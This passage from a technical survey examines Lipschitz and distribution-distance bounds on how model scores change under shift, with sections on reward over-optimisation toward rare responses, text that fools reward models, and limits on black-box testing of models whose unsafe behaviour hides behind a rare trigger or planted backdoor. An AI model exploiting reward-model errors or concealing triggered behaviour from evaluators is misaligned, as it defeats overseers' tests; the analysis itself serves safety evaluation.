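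The choice of pairs also limits the result. Both predictions in a pair are for the same image and prompt, so the slopes are evidence about L_y, not L_x. The largest slope is an L_pair estimate in a space with thousands of dimensions, where pairs can easily miss the steepest direction. However, the pairs follow the directions in which this generator changes its images, which is what interpolation requires. Even along those directions, small slopes did not make interpolation accurate. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual rewards was only 0.45 to 0.49. This was still better than the alternatives tested, and training on the predicted rewards worked well.

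The slope measurements come from the generator before training, and training changed it a great deal. On new prompts with eight generation steps, the average Aesthetic Score rose from 5.7 to 8.2 after training on that reward. In a separate test of the untrained generator, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The trained generator's average score was therefore about six standard deviations above the old average, in a range that the slope measurements probably barely covered.

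### Why training on the reward leaves the sampled region

Training on a reward makes a policy give high-scoring responses more often, including responses that were too rare to appear in any sample. We can calculate how much more often. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a penalty with weight β discourages departures from the starting policy π₀. The optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues derive it, is proportional to

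π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose almost all responses to a prompt have a reward of 0, but responses with a total probability of one in a million have a reward of 2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of the rare responses by e^20, or about 485 million. Their total weight becomes 485, compared with 1 for all the others, so the new policy produces them 99.8% of the time. With a reward of 1 instead of 2, their probability would be only about 2%, so a fairly small increase in reward can make rare responses dominant.

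A developer who estimates L_y before training from 10,000 responses sampled from π₀ has a 99% chance of missing the rare ones. Suppose the estimate from this sample is 5 and the rare responses lie 0.1 from the ordinary ones. With 5 in place of L_y, the policy-shift bound limits the change in average reward to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The average reward actually rises by 2, which exceeds this limit because the true constant is at least 2/0.1 = 20.

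A missed region of prompts becomes common only if users happen to move there, whereas training shifts the policy towards a missed region of responses, more strongly the higher the reward there. A high reward close to ordinary responses also makes L_y large, so training tends to find the pairs of responses for which the estimate is most wrong.

If the rare responses really are better, the developer may welcome the change even though the estimate failed. The danger is that the reward model has overrated them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that true quality eventually falls in a predictable way as training moves a policy away from its starting point. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, random token strings scored about −3 on average on a leading reward model, while meaningless text optimised against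 that model outscored good answers. So even a sample that includes random nonsense, which seems like a natural way to test a reward model far from its training data, can be falsely reassuring.

Repeating the estimate after training helps somewhat. The exploited responses are now common, so a new sample will contain them, and comparing them with the old responses will reveal the steep slope. But by then the developer can have people judge the new responses directly. If training continues, the new estimate has the same weakness, because further training will favour any high-scoring responses the new sample missed. A guarantee made before training needs an upper bound on L_y that holds for responses the current policy almost never gives.

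### Limits on testing when behaviour depends on a rare condition

Using the samples more cleverly would not solve this problem in general. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves limits for any evaluator who sees only a model's outputs. In its setup, the model behaves safely unless its input meets some hidden condition. Test inputs meet the condition with probability ε, and inputs in use meet it with a higher probability δ. When the condition holds, the expected loss is higher by G, on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen without deception, as in one of the paper's examples, where a self-driving car is tested mostly on clear roads and then driven in a snowy region.

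Compare this model with one that is identical except that it stays safe under the condition. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of m random test inputs meets the condition, and the evaluator sees the same results from both models. But their average losses in use differ by δG. Whatever number the evaluator reports, its error averaged over the two models is then at least δG/2. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least

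(δG/2)·(1 − ε)^m.

Srivastava proves a bound half as large as the one above, (δG/4)·(1 − ε)^m. With ε = 1/10,000, δ = 0.2, G = 1 and 1,000 test inputs, Srivastava's bound is about 0.045 and the one above is about 0.09. The evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε random inputs to see the condition at least once with probability 1 − η. For η = 0.05, this is about 30,000, as before.

The limit is much weaker for evaluators who choose each input after seeing earlier outputs. The guaranteed error is only (εG/4)·(1 − mε), or about 0.00002 in the same example. The proof scatters the condition at random over all possible inputs, so no strategy for choosing inputs finds it faster than chance. But this also makes the condition, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so missing it causes little error. To make a condition common in use but still hidden from an active search, the paper assumes that inputs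 in use can contain a secret, such as a cryptographic key, that the evaluator can't feasibly guess. This is a realistic model of a planted backdoor, but not of a car in snow, because an evaluator who thinks of snow can test it.

Access to the model's internals can help. Srivastava considers a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state to detect whether the condition holds. Let γ be the probe's quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. To estimate the average loss in use within an error e, with failure probability η, it is enough to have

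(18/(γ²e²))·ln(12/η)

samples. For γ = 0.8, e = 0.05 and η = 0.05, that is about 62,000. ε doesn't appear in the formula, but the evaluator needs a working probe and inputs from actual use, which are rarely available before release.

These results assume nothing about smoothness, and a certified Lipschitz constant would rule out some of the models they rely on. If a score has constant L, any input where it is lower by G than at a tested input must be at least G/L away from that input. With G = 1 and a certified L of 2, no such input can be closer than 0.5 to a tested one. An estimate of 2 from samples doesn't guarantee this. If no sampled input meets the condition, the safe and unsafe models give the same outputs on every sampled input, so the slopes between those inputs are also the same. The gradients at those inputs match too, unless an input lies on the boundary of the condition.

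## What a loose constant does to a shift guarantee

Since sampled slopes can't certify a Lipschitz constant, a shift guarantee needs a certified upper bound, which may be enormous. To see the cost, suppose a developer will accept a change of at most τ in the average score. The guarantee then covers every shift up to

W1 = τ/L.

Doubling L therefore halves the largest shift that the guarantee covers. The same is true of an upper bound used in place of L.

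### How large a shift the guarantee covers

For a score between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once L·W1 reaches 1, because the average can't change by more than that anyway. With a tolerance of 0.05, this happens at 20 times the largest covered shift:

| L | Largest W1 covered | Vacuous from W1 = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 10^6 | 5 × 10^−8 | 10^−6 |
| 10^264 | 5 × 10^−266 | 10^−264 |

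The last row treats the bound that Newhouse and colleagues certified for a language model as if it applied to a score from 0 to 1. Rounding a number close to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic can change it by about 10^−16, which is more than this guarantee covers.

A constant of 10 may also be too large. Suppose a share p of the prompts each move a distance d and the rest stay the same. The Lipschitz bound on the change is L·p·d, while the total variation bound, which needs no constant, is p. The Lipschitz bound is smaller only if d is below 1/L, or 0.1 for L = 10. In one of the earlier encoders, the instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug were 0.28 apart. With L = 10 and a tolerance of 0.05, the Lipschitz guarantee covers moves of this size in up to 1.8% of prompts, whereas the total variation guarantee covers any change in up to 5% of them.

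### The slope along the paths

Let U be the certified bound, L the exact constant and Δ the actual change in the average score. The guarantee then overstates the change by a factor of

U·W1/|Δ| = (U/L) × (L·W1/|Δ|).

A better algorithm for bounding L can reduce the first factor, which was about 1,100 for the product bound on Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network. The second factor remains even if L is known exactly, because the guarantee applies the steepest slope to all the probability that moves.

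We can find what the change really depends on by following each input from its old position to its new one. Take an optimal coupling (X, Y) of P and Q under straight-line distance, and let D be the distance from X to Y. Along the line between them, let s_t be the slope of f in the direction of travel after a fraction t of the journey. A Lipschitz function has such a slope at almost every point of the line, and integrating it gives f(Y) − f(X) = D·∫s_t dt, with t running from 0 to 1. Averaging over the pairs,

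E_Q[f] − E_P[f] = E[D·∫s_t dt].

Now let S be the average of |s_t| over all the paths, with longer paths counting for more: S = E[D·∫|s_t| dt]/W1. Since |s_t| never exceeds L,

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ S·W1 ≤ L·W1.

This is the path-average inequality. It requires f to be defined along the lines, just as a network is defined at points between token embeddings even though those points don't correspond to any text.

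For example, let the score be 0 up to x = 0.5, rise in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.505, and stay at 1. Its exact Lipschitz constant is L = 200. Test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and in use every input is 0.1 higher, so W1 = 0.1. The Lipschitz bound on the change in average score is 20, which is vacuous because the score only ranges from 0 to 1. The average score actually rises by 0.1. At every stage of the shift, 0.5% of the inputs are on the ramp, where the slope is 200, and the rest are where the score is flat. S is therefore 1, and S·W1 gives exactly 0.1. The on-support constant is still 200, since both distributions include the ramp.

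The path average can also be loose, because it ignores the sign of the slope. If the score is 0.5 + 0.5·sin(20πx), moving every input by 0.1 takes the score through one full period and back to its starting value. The actual change is 0, but S is 20, so the path-average bound is 20 × 0.1 = 2.

A Lipschitz guarantee has to cover every shift of a given size, including the most harmful one, so some of its caution is justified. In the ramp example, the shift within W1 = ρ that raises the average score most takes the inputs closest below the top of the ramp and moves them up to it. Moving all those within a distance a gives a W1 distance of a²/2 and raises the average by a − 0.0025, where 0.0025 is the amount that inputs on the ramp already contributed. For ρ = 0.1, the average can rise or fall by at most about 0.445. The average therefore stays within a tolerance of 0.05 for any shift up to about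 0.0014, and for an equal increase in every input up to 0.05. The guarantee with the exact L covers only shifts up to 0.00025.

The path average explains why the guarantee is loose, but it can't easily replace L. Computing it requires the new inputs, and a developer who has those can score them directly. Estimating it from samples can also miss steep regions, as before, because a much narrower ramp with the same rise is easier to miss but adds just as much to the average slope.

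### The second unknown

W1 is difficult to estimate even with samples from both distributions. The obvious method, the plug-in estimate, matches the two samples so that the average distance between matched points is as small as possible. According to *Statistical optimal transport*, its average error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), the rate given earlier for a single sample, where n is now the size of the smaller sample. No other method can do much better in the worst case, since Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) prove in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* that every estimator has an average error at least proportional to (n log n)^(−1/d) for some pair of distributions.

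W2, a related distance, is the square root of the average squared distance. It is never smaller than W1, so it can replace W1 in the guarantee. Its plug-in error shrinks as n^(−2/d) when the two distributions are well apart, but halving that error at d = 20 still takes about 1,000 times as much data.

Plug-in estimates of Wasserstein distance tend to be too high. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) gives an extreme case for squared W2, where the estimate uses one point drawn from each of two identical distributions and averages twice the variance, although the true distance is 0. W1 is also biased upward, because it is convex in the two distributions. For example, if two samples each contain 10,000 random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, a vector's nearest neighbor in the other sample is typically about 1.3 away, so the estimated W1 is at least about 1.3. With a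 tolerance of 0.05, L would have to be below 0.04 for the guarantee to cover this nonexistent shift. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, which should make the bias smaller.

At least this bias errs on the safe side. If no two inputs are more than B apart and both samples have size n, replacing one input changes the estimate by at most B/n. A standard inequality (McDiarmid's) then gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

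W1(P, Q) ≤ plug-in estimate + B·√(ln(1/η)/n).

The margin doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For the vectors above, B = 2, so the margin is only 0.035 at 95% confidence. A developer with samples from both distributions can therefore get a valid upper bound on W1, though in high dimensions the bound may be far too large to be useful.

Other methods can err dangerously by underestimating the shift. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* uses the duality formula, training a network, called a critic, to be the 1-Lipschitz function whose average differs most between the two samples. An imperfect critic gives too small a difference, so it underestimates the distance between the samples. Comparing only a few chosen features, such as prompt length and topic, can also miss part of the shift. If the distributions differ in only k directions, Niles-Weed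 and Rigollet's method finds those directions by searching over all projections onto k dimensions. Its error then shrinks almost as if the data had k dimensions, but they also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve this.

Before release, a developer has no samples from Q and so has to assume a maximum distance. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) bounds a transformer's loss on every distribution within W1 distance r of its training sample. The paper chooses r from the sample size and a confidence level, so that this set probably includes the distribution that produced the sample. This r allows for sampling error, but users' prompts may come from a different distribution, which could be further than r from the sample. The shifts after earlier releases are some guide to how large r should be, provided the next shift is no larger.

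### TRACE

For TRACE, their bound on the effect of replacing a model, Anjidani and colleagues try to estimate every term. The old model's training data come from P and the new model's from Q, and the bound limits the change in average loss on P. A developer with enough labelled data from P could measure this change directly, so the main purpose is to explain it, or to predict it without new labels. The bound comes from going from the old model's loss on P to the new model's loss on P in five steps:

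- from the old model's loss on P to its loss on the training sample, which differ by its generalisation gap G_old
- from the old model's loss on that sample to its loss on the new sample, which differ by at most L_old·W1 plus noise in the labels
- from the old model to the new one on the new sample, where the loss changes by at most √2 times M, the average distance between the two models' outputs
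- from the new model's loss on that sample to its loss on Q, which differ by G_new
- from the new model's loss on Q to its loss on P, which differ by at most L_new·W1.

Adding these gives

|change in loss| ≤ G_old + G_new + √2·M + (L_old + L_new)·W1 + sampling margins.

The factor √2 applies to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. TRACE sets L_old and L_new to the 99th percentiles of the gradient norms on held-out examples. As the first section explained, the final bound holds only if these percentiles are at least as large as the true constants, which is almost never possible.

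Even the percentile itself is uncertain. Anjidani and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which says that with probability 1 − η, the share of sampled gradients below any given size is within

ε = √(ln(2/η)/(2m))

of the true share, where m is the number of held-out examples. The paper describes ε as the possible error in the gradient norm, but it is an error in probability. The true 99th percentile lies between the sample's percentiles at 0.99 − ε and 0.99 + ε. If ε is 0.01 or more, the upper end is at or beyond the 100th percentile, and the sample sets no limit there, because unseen gradients may be larger than any in it. For 95% confidence, a finite upper limit therefore requires

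m > ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

The synthetic experiments used datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples and held out 15% of each, so m ranged from 150 to 750 and ε from 0.11 down to 0.05.

The requirement is this large because the inequality covers all percentiles at once. A simpler method for the 99th percentile alone needs only 299 examples. The chance that all 299 gradients fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so the largest is an upper limit on that percentile with 95% confidence.

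Knowing the percentile exactly would still not be enough. In the ramp example, 99.5% of the gradients are zero, so the 99th percentile is 0. Used in place of L, it predicts no change at all, but the average rises by 0.1. To use a smaller slope s validly, we need an allowance for paths that cross steeper ground. Let p be the probability that a path does so, and let R again be the range of the score. Every other path changes the score by at most s times its length, so

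|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ s·W1 + R·p.

With s = 0, the paths that cross the ramp are those that start between 0.4 and 0.505, so p = 0.105. The bound is 0.105, close to the true change of 0.1. Only 0.5% of the inputs are on the ramp, but 10.5% of the paths cross it. A percentile of gradients at the inputs can't provide p, because p also depends on where the inputs move.

In the vision experiments, the units also don't match. TRACE takes gradients with respect to pixels but measures the shift in features from an image classifier, then multiplies that shift by a conversion factor that is 1 by default. It uses squared distances too, so a shift that moves every input by 0.1 counts as about 0.01. These choices can make the shift term much too small.

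### TRACE as a ranking and as a gate

TRACE was better at ranking shifts by their effect on loss than at bounding the size of that effect. In synthetic tests with increasingly severe shifts, a simplified score had a rank correlation with the true change in loss of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.76 to 0.82 on another, where 1 means the same order. In the representative runs, the full bound was about 34 to 131 times the true change. In one of them, the loss changed by 0.71 and the bound was 32.7, nearly all of it from the model-change term.

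The main practical test was a deployment gate, a rule for deciding whether a new model may replace the old one. Anjidani and colleagues took a classifier trained on photographs and 20 candidate replacements tuned on sketches. They called a candidate harmful if it raised the loss on photographs by more than 0.13, and 11 of the 20 did. The gate score, M plus the new model's L times the shift, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true change in loss. It ranked every harmful candidate above every harmless one. A simple baseline that used the models' confidence in their answers ranked 97 of the 99 harmful-harmless pairs correctly. At the two other thresholds tested, the methods tied on this measure.

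This is good evidence for the gate in that setting, but not for the Lipschitz estimate. All the candidates had learned from sketches, so the measured shift was nearly the same for each, and according to the paper the gate score was effectively M alone. M is the distance between two models' outputs, which can be calculated without L or W1.

Another experiment compared two ways of choosing which paintings to label before retraining the model. After five rounds, TRACE's simplified score was 79.9 for the first and 44.8 for the second, so the first should have changed performance on photographs more. But the first changed the error rate by 4.5 percentage points and the second by 5.1. The paper also divides these scores by the changes in error rate and reports the ratios, about 6 to 30, as a measure of the bound's tightness. They don't measure it, because the scores are in units of loss and the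 changes are in percentage points.

The theoretical support for the ranking is weaker than it seems. In a linear regression example, the paper concludes that the true change and the bound both grow in proportion to the shift, but its formula for the models' weights implies that the true change grows with the square of the shift. If the shift becomes ten times smaller, the change in loss becomes about 100 times smaller, while the bound becomes only ten times smaller. The order of the shifts stays the same, but the bound becomes looser as the shift shrinks.

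### What a bound with an unknown constant is good for

Many theorems assume that L exists. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) assumes that one L holds for every solution training can choose, and uses it to compare error bounds for two robust training methods with one for ordinary training. It notes that many common losses, such as the logistic loss, are Lipschitz. But when a neural network makes the prediction, L must also include the network's constant, which is the hard part to estimate.

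Such a theorem can show which quantities matter. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) asks how well ordinary training on P performs when the data in use come from some Q within distance ρ. The proof moves between P and Q twice, once for the trained solution and once for the best solution under Q, and allows for sampling error both times. If e is the largest sampling error for any solution, these steps give

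excess loss under Q ≤ 2Lρ + 2e.

More training data from P reduces e but not Lρ. Once e is small compared with Lρ, the bound can fall much further only if the training data come closer to Q or the loss becomes smoother. We can conclude this without knowing L, but we need L to tell when e is that small.

Sometimes it matters only whether L is above or below a threshold. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) studies a network that predicts the next state of an oil and gas reservoir, then takes that prediction as its next input, so errors can build up as in the earlier simulator bound. If each prediction is off by at most 0.01, the bound on the total error never exceeds 0.1 for L = 0.9 but reaches 11.6 after 50 steps for L = 1.1. The paper uses this to explain why a model with a small one-step error failed badly at predicting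 gas over many steps. That explanation is plausible, but an L above 1 shows only that the error could grow.

L also cancels out when comparing the bounds for one model under two possible shifts, so the shift with the larger W1 has the larger bound. A developer choosing between two test sets can therefore prefer the one closer to the prompts from a pilot release. However, the smaller shift may cause the larger actual change if the function is steeper where that shift occurs. Comparing two models under the same shift is harder, because their constants differ and the certified bounds may be too large by very different factors.

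A bound can guide design too. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* proposes treatments with the help of a model f̂ that predicts how well a treatment f will work. The error f − f̂ has a Lipschitz constant of at most the sum of the two functions' constants, K and K̂, so

average error on new treatments ≤ average error on known ones + (K + K̂)·W1.

The method can't change K or K̂ and doesn't estimate them, but it can control which treatments it proposes, so it limits W1. With a language model making the proposals, it had the best average rank among 11 methods on five tasks. Adding the same constraints to two standard optimisers improved one on only one of the five tasks and the other on three, which the paper attributes to the optimisers' lack of medical knowledge. The inequality is a good reason to try limiting W1, but it isn't evidence that doing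 so will help.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (*Dual-Frontier*, 2026) study agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. They bound the error in a plan's predicted return by summing, over the plan's steps, the reward error plus a Lipschitz constant times the W1 error in the predicted next state. They call the Lipschitz assumption indispensable for this bound, because a small error in the state could otherwise cause a large one in the return. Yet their rule for accepting a plan compares its predicted advantage with an error limit calibrated on earlier comparisons, without using the constant. The next section discusses this kind of guarantee.

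Even a sampled lower estimate of L is useful, because it limits the shift that any Lipschitz guarantee can cover. If a developer finds a slope of 5 between two inputs that the guarantee must cover, then L is at least 5. With a tolerance of 0.05, no certified bound can extend the guarantee beyond W1 = 0.01 under the same metric. If the expected shift is 0.03, the developer can stop tightening the bound and look for a different metric or a different kind of guarantee.

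## Guarantees that avoid estimating the constant

A developer can avoid estimating a finished network's constant by building a network whose constant is known, or by adding noise that makes any bounded score smooth. Some distances between distributions give guarantees that require knowing only the score's range, and a penalty during training can limit how far a policy moves. All of these methods have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy or a guarantee that covers only some kinds of shift.

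### Building in a known constant

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed their method, LipsLev, for classifiers that read text one character at a time. The classifier turns each character into an embedding, applies a convolution (which combines the vectors of neighbouring characters) and a ReLU, adds up the results over all positions, and multiplies the sum by a final matrix to score each class. ERP distance makes it possible to compare sequences of different lengths between these steps, so each step has its own constant:

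- One edit changes the embedded text by at most the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
- A convolution that spans q characters uses q matrices, and its constant is at most the sum of their norms.
- The last step contributes the norm of the difference between two classes' weights.

The product G limits how much one edit can change the margin between two classes. If the margin is m, changing the answer takes at least m/G edits.

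Ordinary training makes G too large for this to help. On a standard set of film-review sentences, a classifier with 87.2% accuracy had G = 129, and the method verified none of its answers. LipsLev therefore divides the output of every layer by that layer's constant, which keeps G at 1 or below. Accuracy then fell to 66.6%, compared with about 56% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The method could verify only 7.2% of sentences against a single edit.

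The results were better on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The classifier was right on 74.80% of texts, and LipsLev proved that 38.80% would stay right after any one edit and 13.93% after any two. Trying every single edit, up to 85,686 per text, showed that 62.07% stay right after any one edit, so LipsLev proved this for a little over 60% of the texts where it is true. LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive search, which isn't feasible for two edits.

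These figures also give a shift guarantee. Suppose users' texts differ from the test texts by half an edit on average and keep their correct labels. In the worst case, one edit goes to each of the 36.0% of texts that the classifier gets right but LipsLev can't verify at distance 1. The remaining 0.14 edits per text can make the classifier get another 7.0% of texts wrong, at two edits each, which leaves an accuracy of at least 31.8%. Without the proofs, we would have to assume that one edit can cause an error on any text, and the guaranteed accuracy would be 24.8%.

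The classifiers in these experiments had a single convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to using the method on transformers. First, tokenisers group characters before they reach the network, so the method would also need a constant for the tokeniser. Second, character-level transformers perform poorly on some classification tasks. Finally, standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and the earlier transformers with a small certified bound predicted text much less accurately. Reward models add another difficulty because a good one needs a large constant in edit distance.

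### Adding noise to the input

Noise can make a score smooth without any change to the network. Let h be a score between 0 and 1, and let h̄(x) be its average when we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. For two inputs a distance d apart, the noisy versions follow two bell curves of the same shape whose centres are d apart. The total variation distance between the curves is

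ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Since h lies between 0 and 1, its averages under the two curves differ by at most ψ(d). The slope of ψ is greatest at d = 0, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)), so h̄ has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.4/σ, however steep h is. This is the same effect that made a pass/fail reward smooth under a random policy.

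Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, turn this into a guarantee for distributions. They average the inequality over the pairs in an optimal coupling and apply Jensen's inequality, which works because ψ is concave:

|E_P[h̄] − E_Q[h̄]| ≤ ψ(W1(P, Q)).

In the earlier ramp example, the score rose from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.505, every input moved by 0.1, and the Lipschitz bound on the change in the average score was 20. Smoothing the score with noise of σ = 0.1 lowers the constant from 200 to at most 4, and the new bound is 0.38. The average of the smoothed score actually changes by about 0.1.

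In high dimensions, the noise has to be much larger than the shifts it protects against. With 4,096 coordinates and σ = 0.1, the noise moves an input by about 6.4, but with a tolerance of 0.05 the guarantee covers shifts only up to W1 = 0.0125. The network must therefore perform well on inputs moved about 500 times as far as the largest shift covered. Kumar and colleagues train on noisy inputs, which helps.

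Adding noise to a few meaningful properties instead of every pixel also avoids the problem. In one experiment, researchers rotated the hue of small photographs by a random angle before classifying them. If every angle is equally likely, a photograph and a recoloured copy of it produce the same distribution of noisy images, so ψ = 0. The classifier's accuracy is then at least 87.9% under any shift in hue. Showing the classifier one randomly chosen colour channel guaranteed an accuracy of at least 87.1% under any shift in the balance of red, green and blue. Computing such a certificate from 100,000 samples, at 99.9% confidence, took about 25 seconds.

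The guarantees are strong but apply to a narrow class of shifts. Under the metric, two photographs are infinitely far apart unless one is a recoloured version of the other with the same label, so the certificate does not cover changes in what the photographs show. The method also requires someone to know in advance which properties will change. Kumar and colleagues leave harder shifts, including shifts in user preferences, for future work.

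The guarantee applies to h̄, not h. For example, a score that is 1 at every token embedding and 0 everywhere else has h̄ = 0, because noise almost never lands exactly on an embedding. A developer who tests a model with noise must therefore also release it with noise.

For a policy and a reward model, it matters which prompt the reward model sees. If the policy and the reward model both receive the noisy prompt, the bound above applies to the whole score. But users want a good answer to the prompt they wrote. If the reward model judges the response against the original prompt, the noise smooths only the policy. The distributions of responses can't be further apart in total variation than the noisy prompts that produced them, so the earlier total variation bound gives

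Lip(g_π) ≤ L_x + 0.4·R/σ.

Noise therefore removes the need to know anything about the policy, but L_x still has to come from the reward model.

### Noise for text

We can't add normal noise to words, but we can delete each token independently with probability p. For two texts k edits apart, we use the same random choices for the tokens they share. With probability p^k, every token that differs is deleted and the remaining texts are identical, so the smoothed score changes by at most 1 − p^k. This bound is concave in k, so Kumar and colleagues' argument gives a bound of 1 − p^W1 for a shift in distribution, with W1 measured in edits.

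If W1 is one edit, keeping the change to at most 0.05 requires p = 0.95. A 100-token prompt would then lose about 95 tokens. The few that remain may be enough to identify the topic of a news article, but rarely enough to answer a question.

*AdaptDel* (2025) certifies text classifiers in edit distance by random deletion, with a deletion rate that can adapt. Its certificates hold with high probability, as do those in *CluCERT* (2025), which covers changes to individual words. If the method keeps s of a text's n words at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of d changed words is

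Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For s = 5 and n = 100, Δ is 0.05 for one changed word and 0.42 for ten. *CluCERT* multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that represents how stably the method recovers a text's meaning. A smaller γ certifies more texts, so the certificate is only as reliable as the value of γ.

Randomly corrupting tokens makes it possible to certify robustness without checking each of the many edits an attacker could make. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows that for common kinds of token noise, the worst case depends only on how many tokens the attacker may change, not on which ones, so a single representative edit is enough to compute the certificate.

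### Distances that need no constant

When total variation is hard to calculate, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can replace it in the bound R·TV(P, Q), where R is again the score's range. KL(P, Q) is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2), and so

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ R·√(KL(P, Q)/2).

A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to a tenth of the range. The bound is vacuous from KL = 2 upwards.

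Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, get a tighter result from the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)·Q(x)), summed over all inputs x.

The idea is to represent each distribution by the square roots of its probabilities. These form a vector of length 1, and the angle b between the vectors for P and Q satisfies cos b = 1 − H². For a pass/fail score, write the error rate on P as sin²a. The formula of Weber and colleagues then simplifies to

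error rate on Q ≤ sin²(a + b), if a + b ≤ 90°.

At a Hellinger distance of H = 0.1, b is 8.1°. An error rate of 10% can rise to at most 20.0%, and one of 1% to at most 5.7%. Total variation can be as high as 0.141 at this distance, so a bound based on it alone would allow error rates of 24.1% and 15.1%. The Hellinger bound is lower because it uses how often the model fails on P as well as the size of the shift. For other bounded losses, the bound uses the loss's mean, variance and maximum.

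Total variation gives a tighter bound when a few inputs are entirely new. If 2% of the inputs in the new distribution never occur under P, H is again 0.1 but TV is only 0.02. An error rate of 10% can then rise to at most 12% by the total variation bound, compared with 20% by the Hellinger bound.

Weber and colleagues need only a model's outputs on a sample from P, so they could certify models as large as EfficientNet-B7, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the language model BERT. They compared their Hellinger certificate with two based on Wasserstein distance, by Sinha and colleagues (2018) and by Cranko and colleagues (2021). Neither could handle the larger models, so the comparison used small feedforward networks and artificial data from a mixture of normal distributions, with every input shifted by the same vector. The Sinha certificate, which needs the Lipschitz constant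 of a gradient, soon became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks got wider or deeper. The Hellinger certificate hardly changed, because it depends on the network only through the mean and variance of its loss.

This is what we would expect from the sizes of the bounds on neural networks, but the artificial data also suited the Hellinger distance. If a normal distribution with standard deviation σ moves by a distance δ, then

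H² = 1 − exp(−δ²/(8σ²)).

For δ = 0.1, the Hellinger distance H is 0.035 if σ = 1 but almost exactly 1 if σ = 0.01. The Wasserstein distance W1 is 0.1 in both cases. H is small only if the distribution is wide enough for the old and new versions to overlap.

Prompt distributions overlap very little. When two distributions share no inputs, the Hellinger distance H and total variation both reach their maximum of 1 and KL divergence is infinite, so none of the three distinguishes lightly reworded prompts from prompts in another language. Developers also don't know the probabilities of users' prompts, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating H from data as largely an open problem.

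### The same W1, two different winners

Suppose a score between 0 and 1 has a certified Lipschitz constant of 5, and two shifts both have W1 = 0.01. In the first, users reword every prompt slightly, moving each by 0.01. In the second, 99% of the prompts stay the same, and new prompts at a distance of 1 replace the rest.

| Shift | TV | Limit from L·W1 | Limit from R·TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt moves by 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
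| 1% of prompts move by 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The Lipschitz bound is useful for the rewording, where total variation gives no information. For the replacement, the total variation bound is five times tighter and holds whatever the Lipschitz constant is.

If both changes happen, we can use the Lipschitz bound for the rewording and total variation for the replacement. Rewording the test prompts changes the average by at most 0.05, and then replacing 1% of them changes it by at most another 0.01, for a total of at most 0.06. The Lipschitz bound alone would give about 0.1, and total variation alone would give 1. To split the shift this way, we need to know which part is rewording and which is replacement, and we still need a certified Lipschitz constant for the rewording.

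### Limiting how far the policy moves

Distances based on probabilities are much more practical for a change of policy than for a change of prompts, because a language model gives the probability of every response it generates. A developer can estimate the KL divergence between a trained policy π and its starting point π₀ by sampling responses. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any score with range R changes by at most R·√(KL/2). This bound holds for both the reward model's score and the true quality of the responses, which nobody can compute.

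The same inequality bounds how much training can improve the policy. The divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average of 0.01 per token gives 2 after 200 tokens, which makes the bound vacuous.

The usual training method subtracts β·KL from the reward, and KL is large when the policy moves to rare responses, even if they are close to ordinary ones. In the earlier example, training with β = 0.1 made responses with a total probability of one in a million almost certain. The KL divergence between the old and new policies was about 13.8, so the penalty was about 1.4, too small to offset the reward of 2. The rare responses were only 0.1 from the ordinary ones, so W1 was about 0.1, and a penalty of β·W1 would have prevented the change only with β above 20.

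That threshold is no accident. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, prove that maximising the reward minus β·W1(π, π₀) is the same as maximising the worst-case reward when the reward model may have errors with a Lipschitz constant of up to β. We can see why from the shift guarantee. Let r* be the true reward, and suppose the error r − r* has a constant of at most β in the response. Its average then changes by at most β·W1 between the two policies, and so

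true improvement ≥ measured improvement − β·W1(π, π₀).

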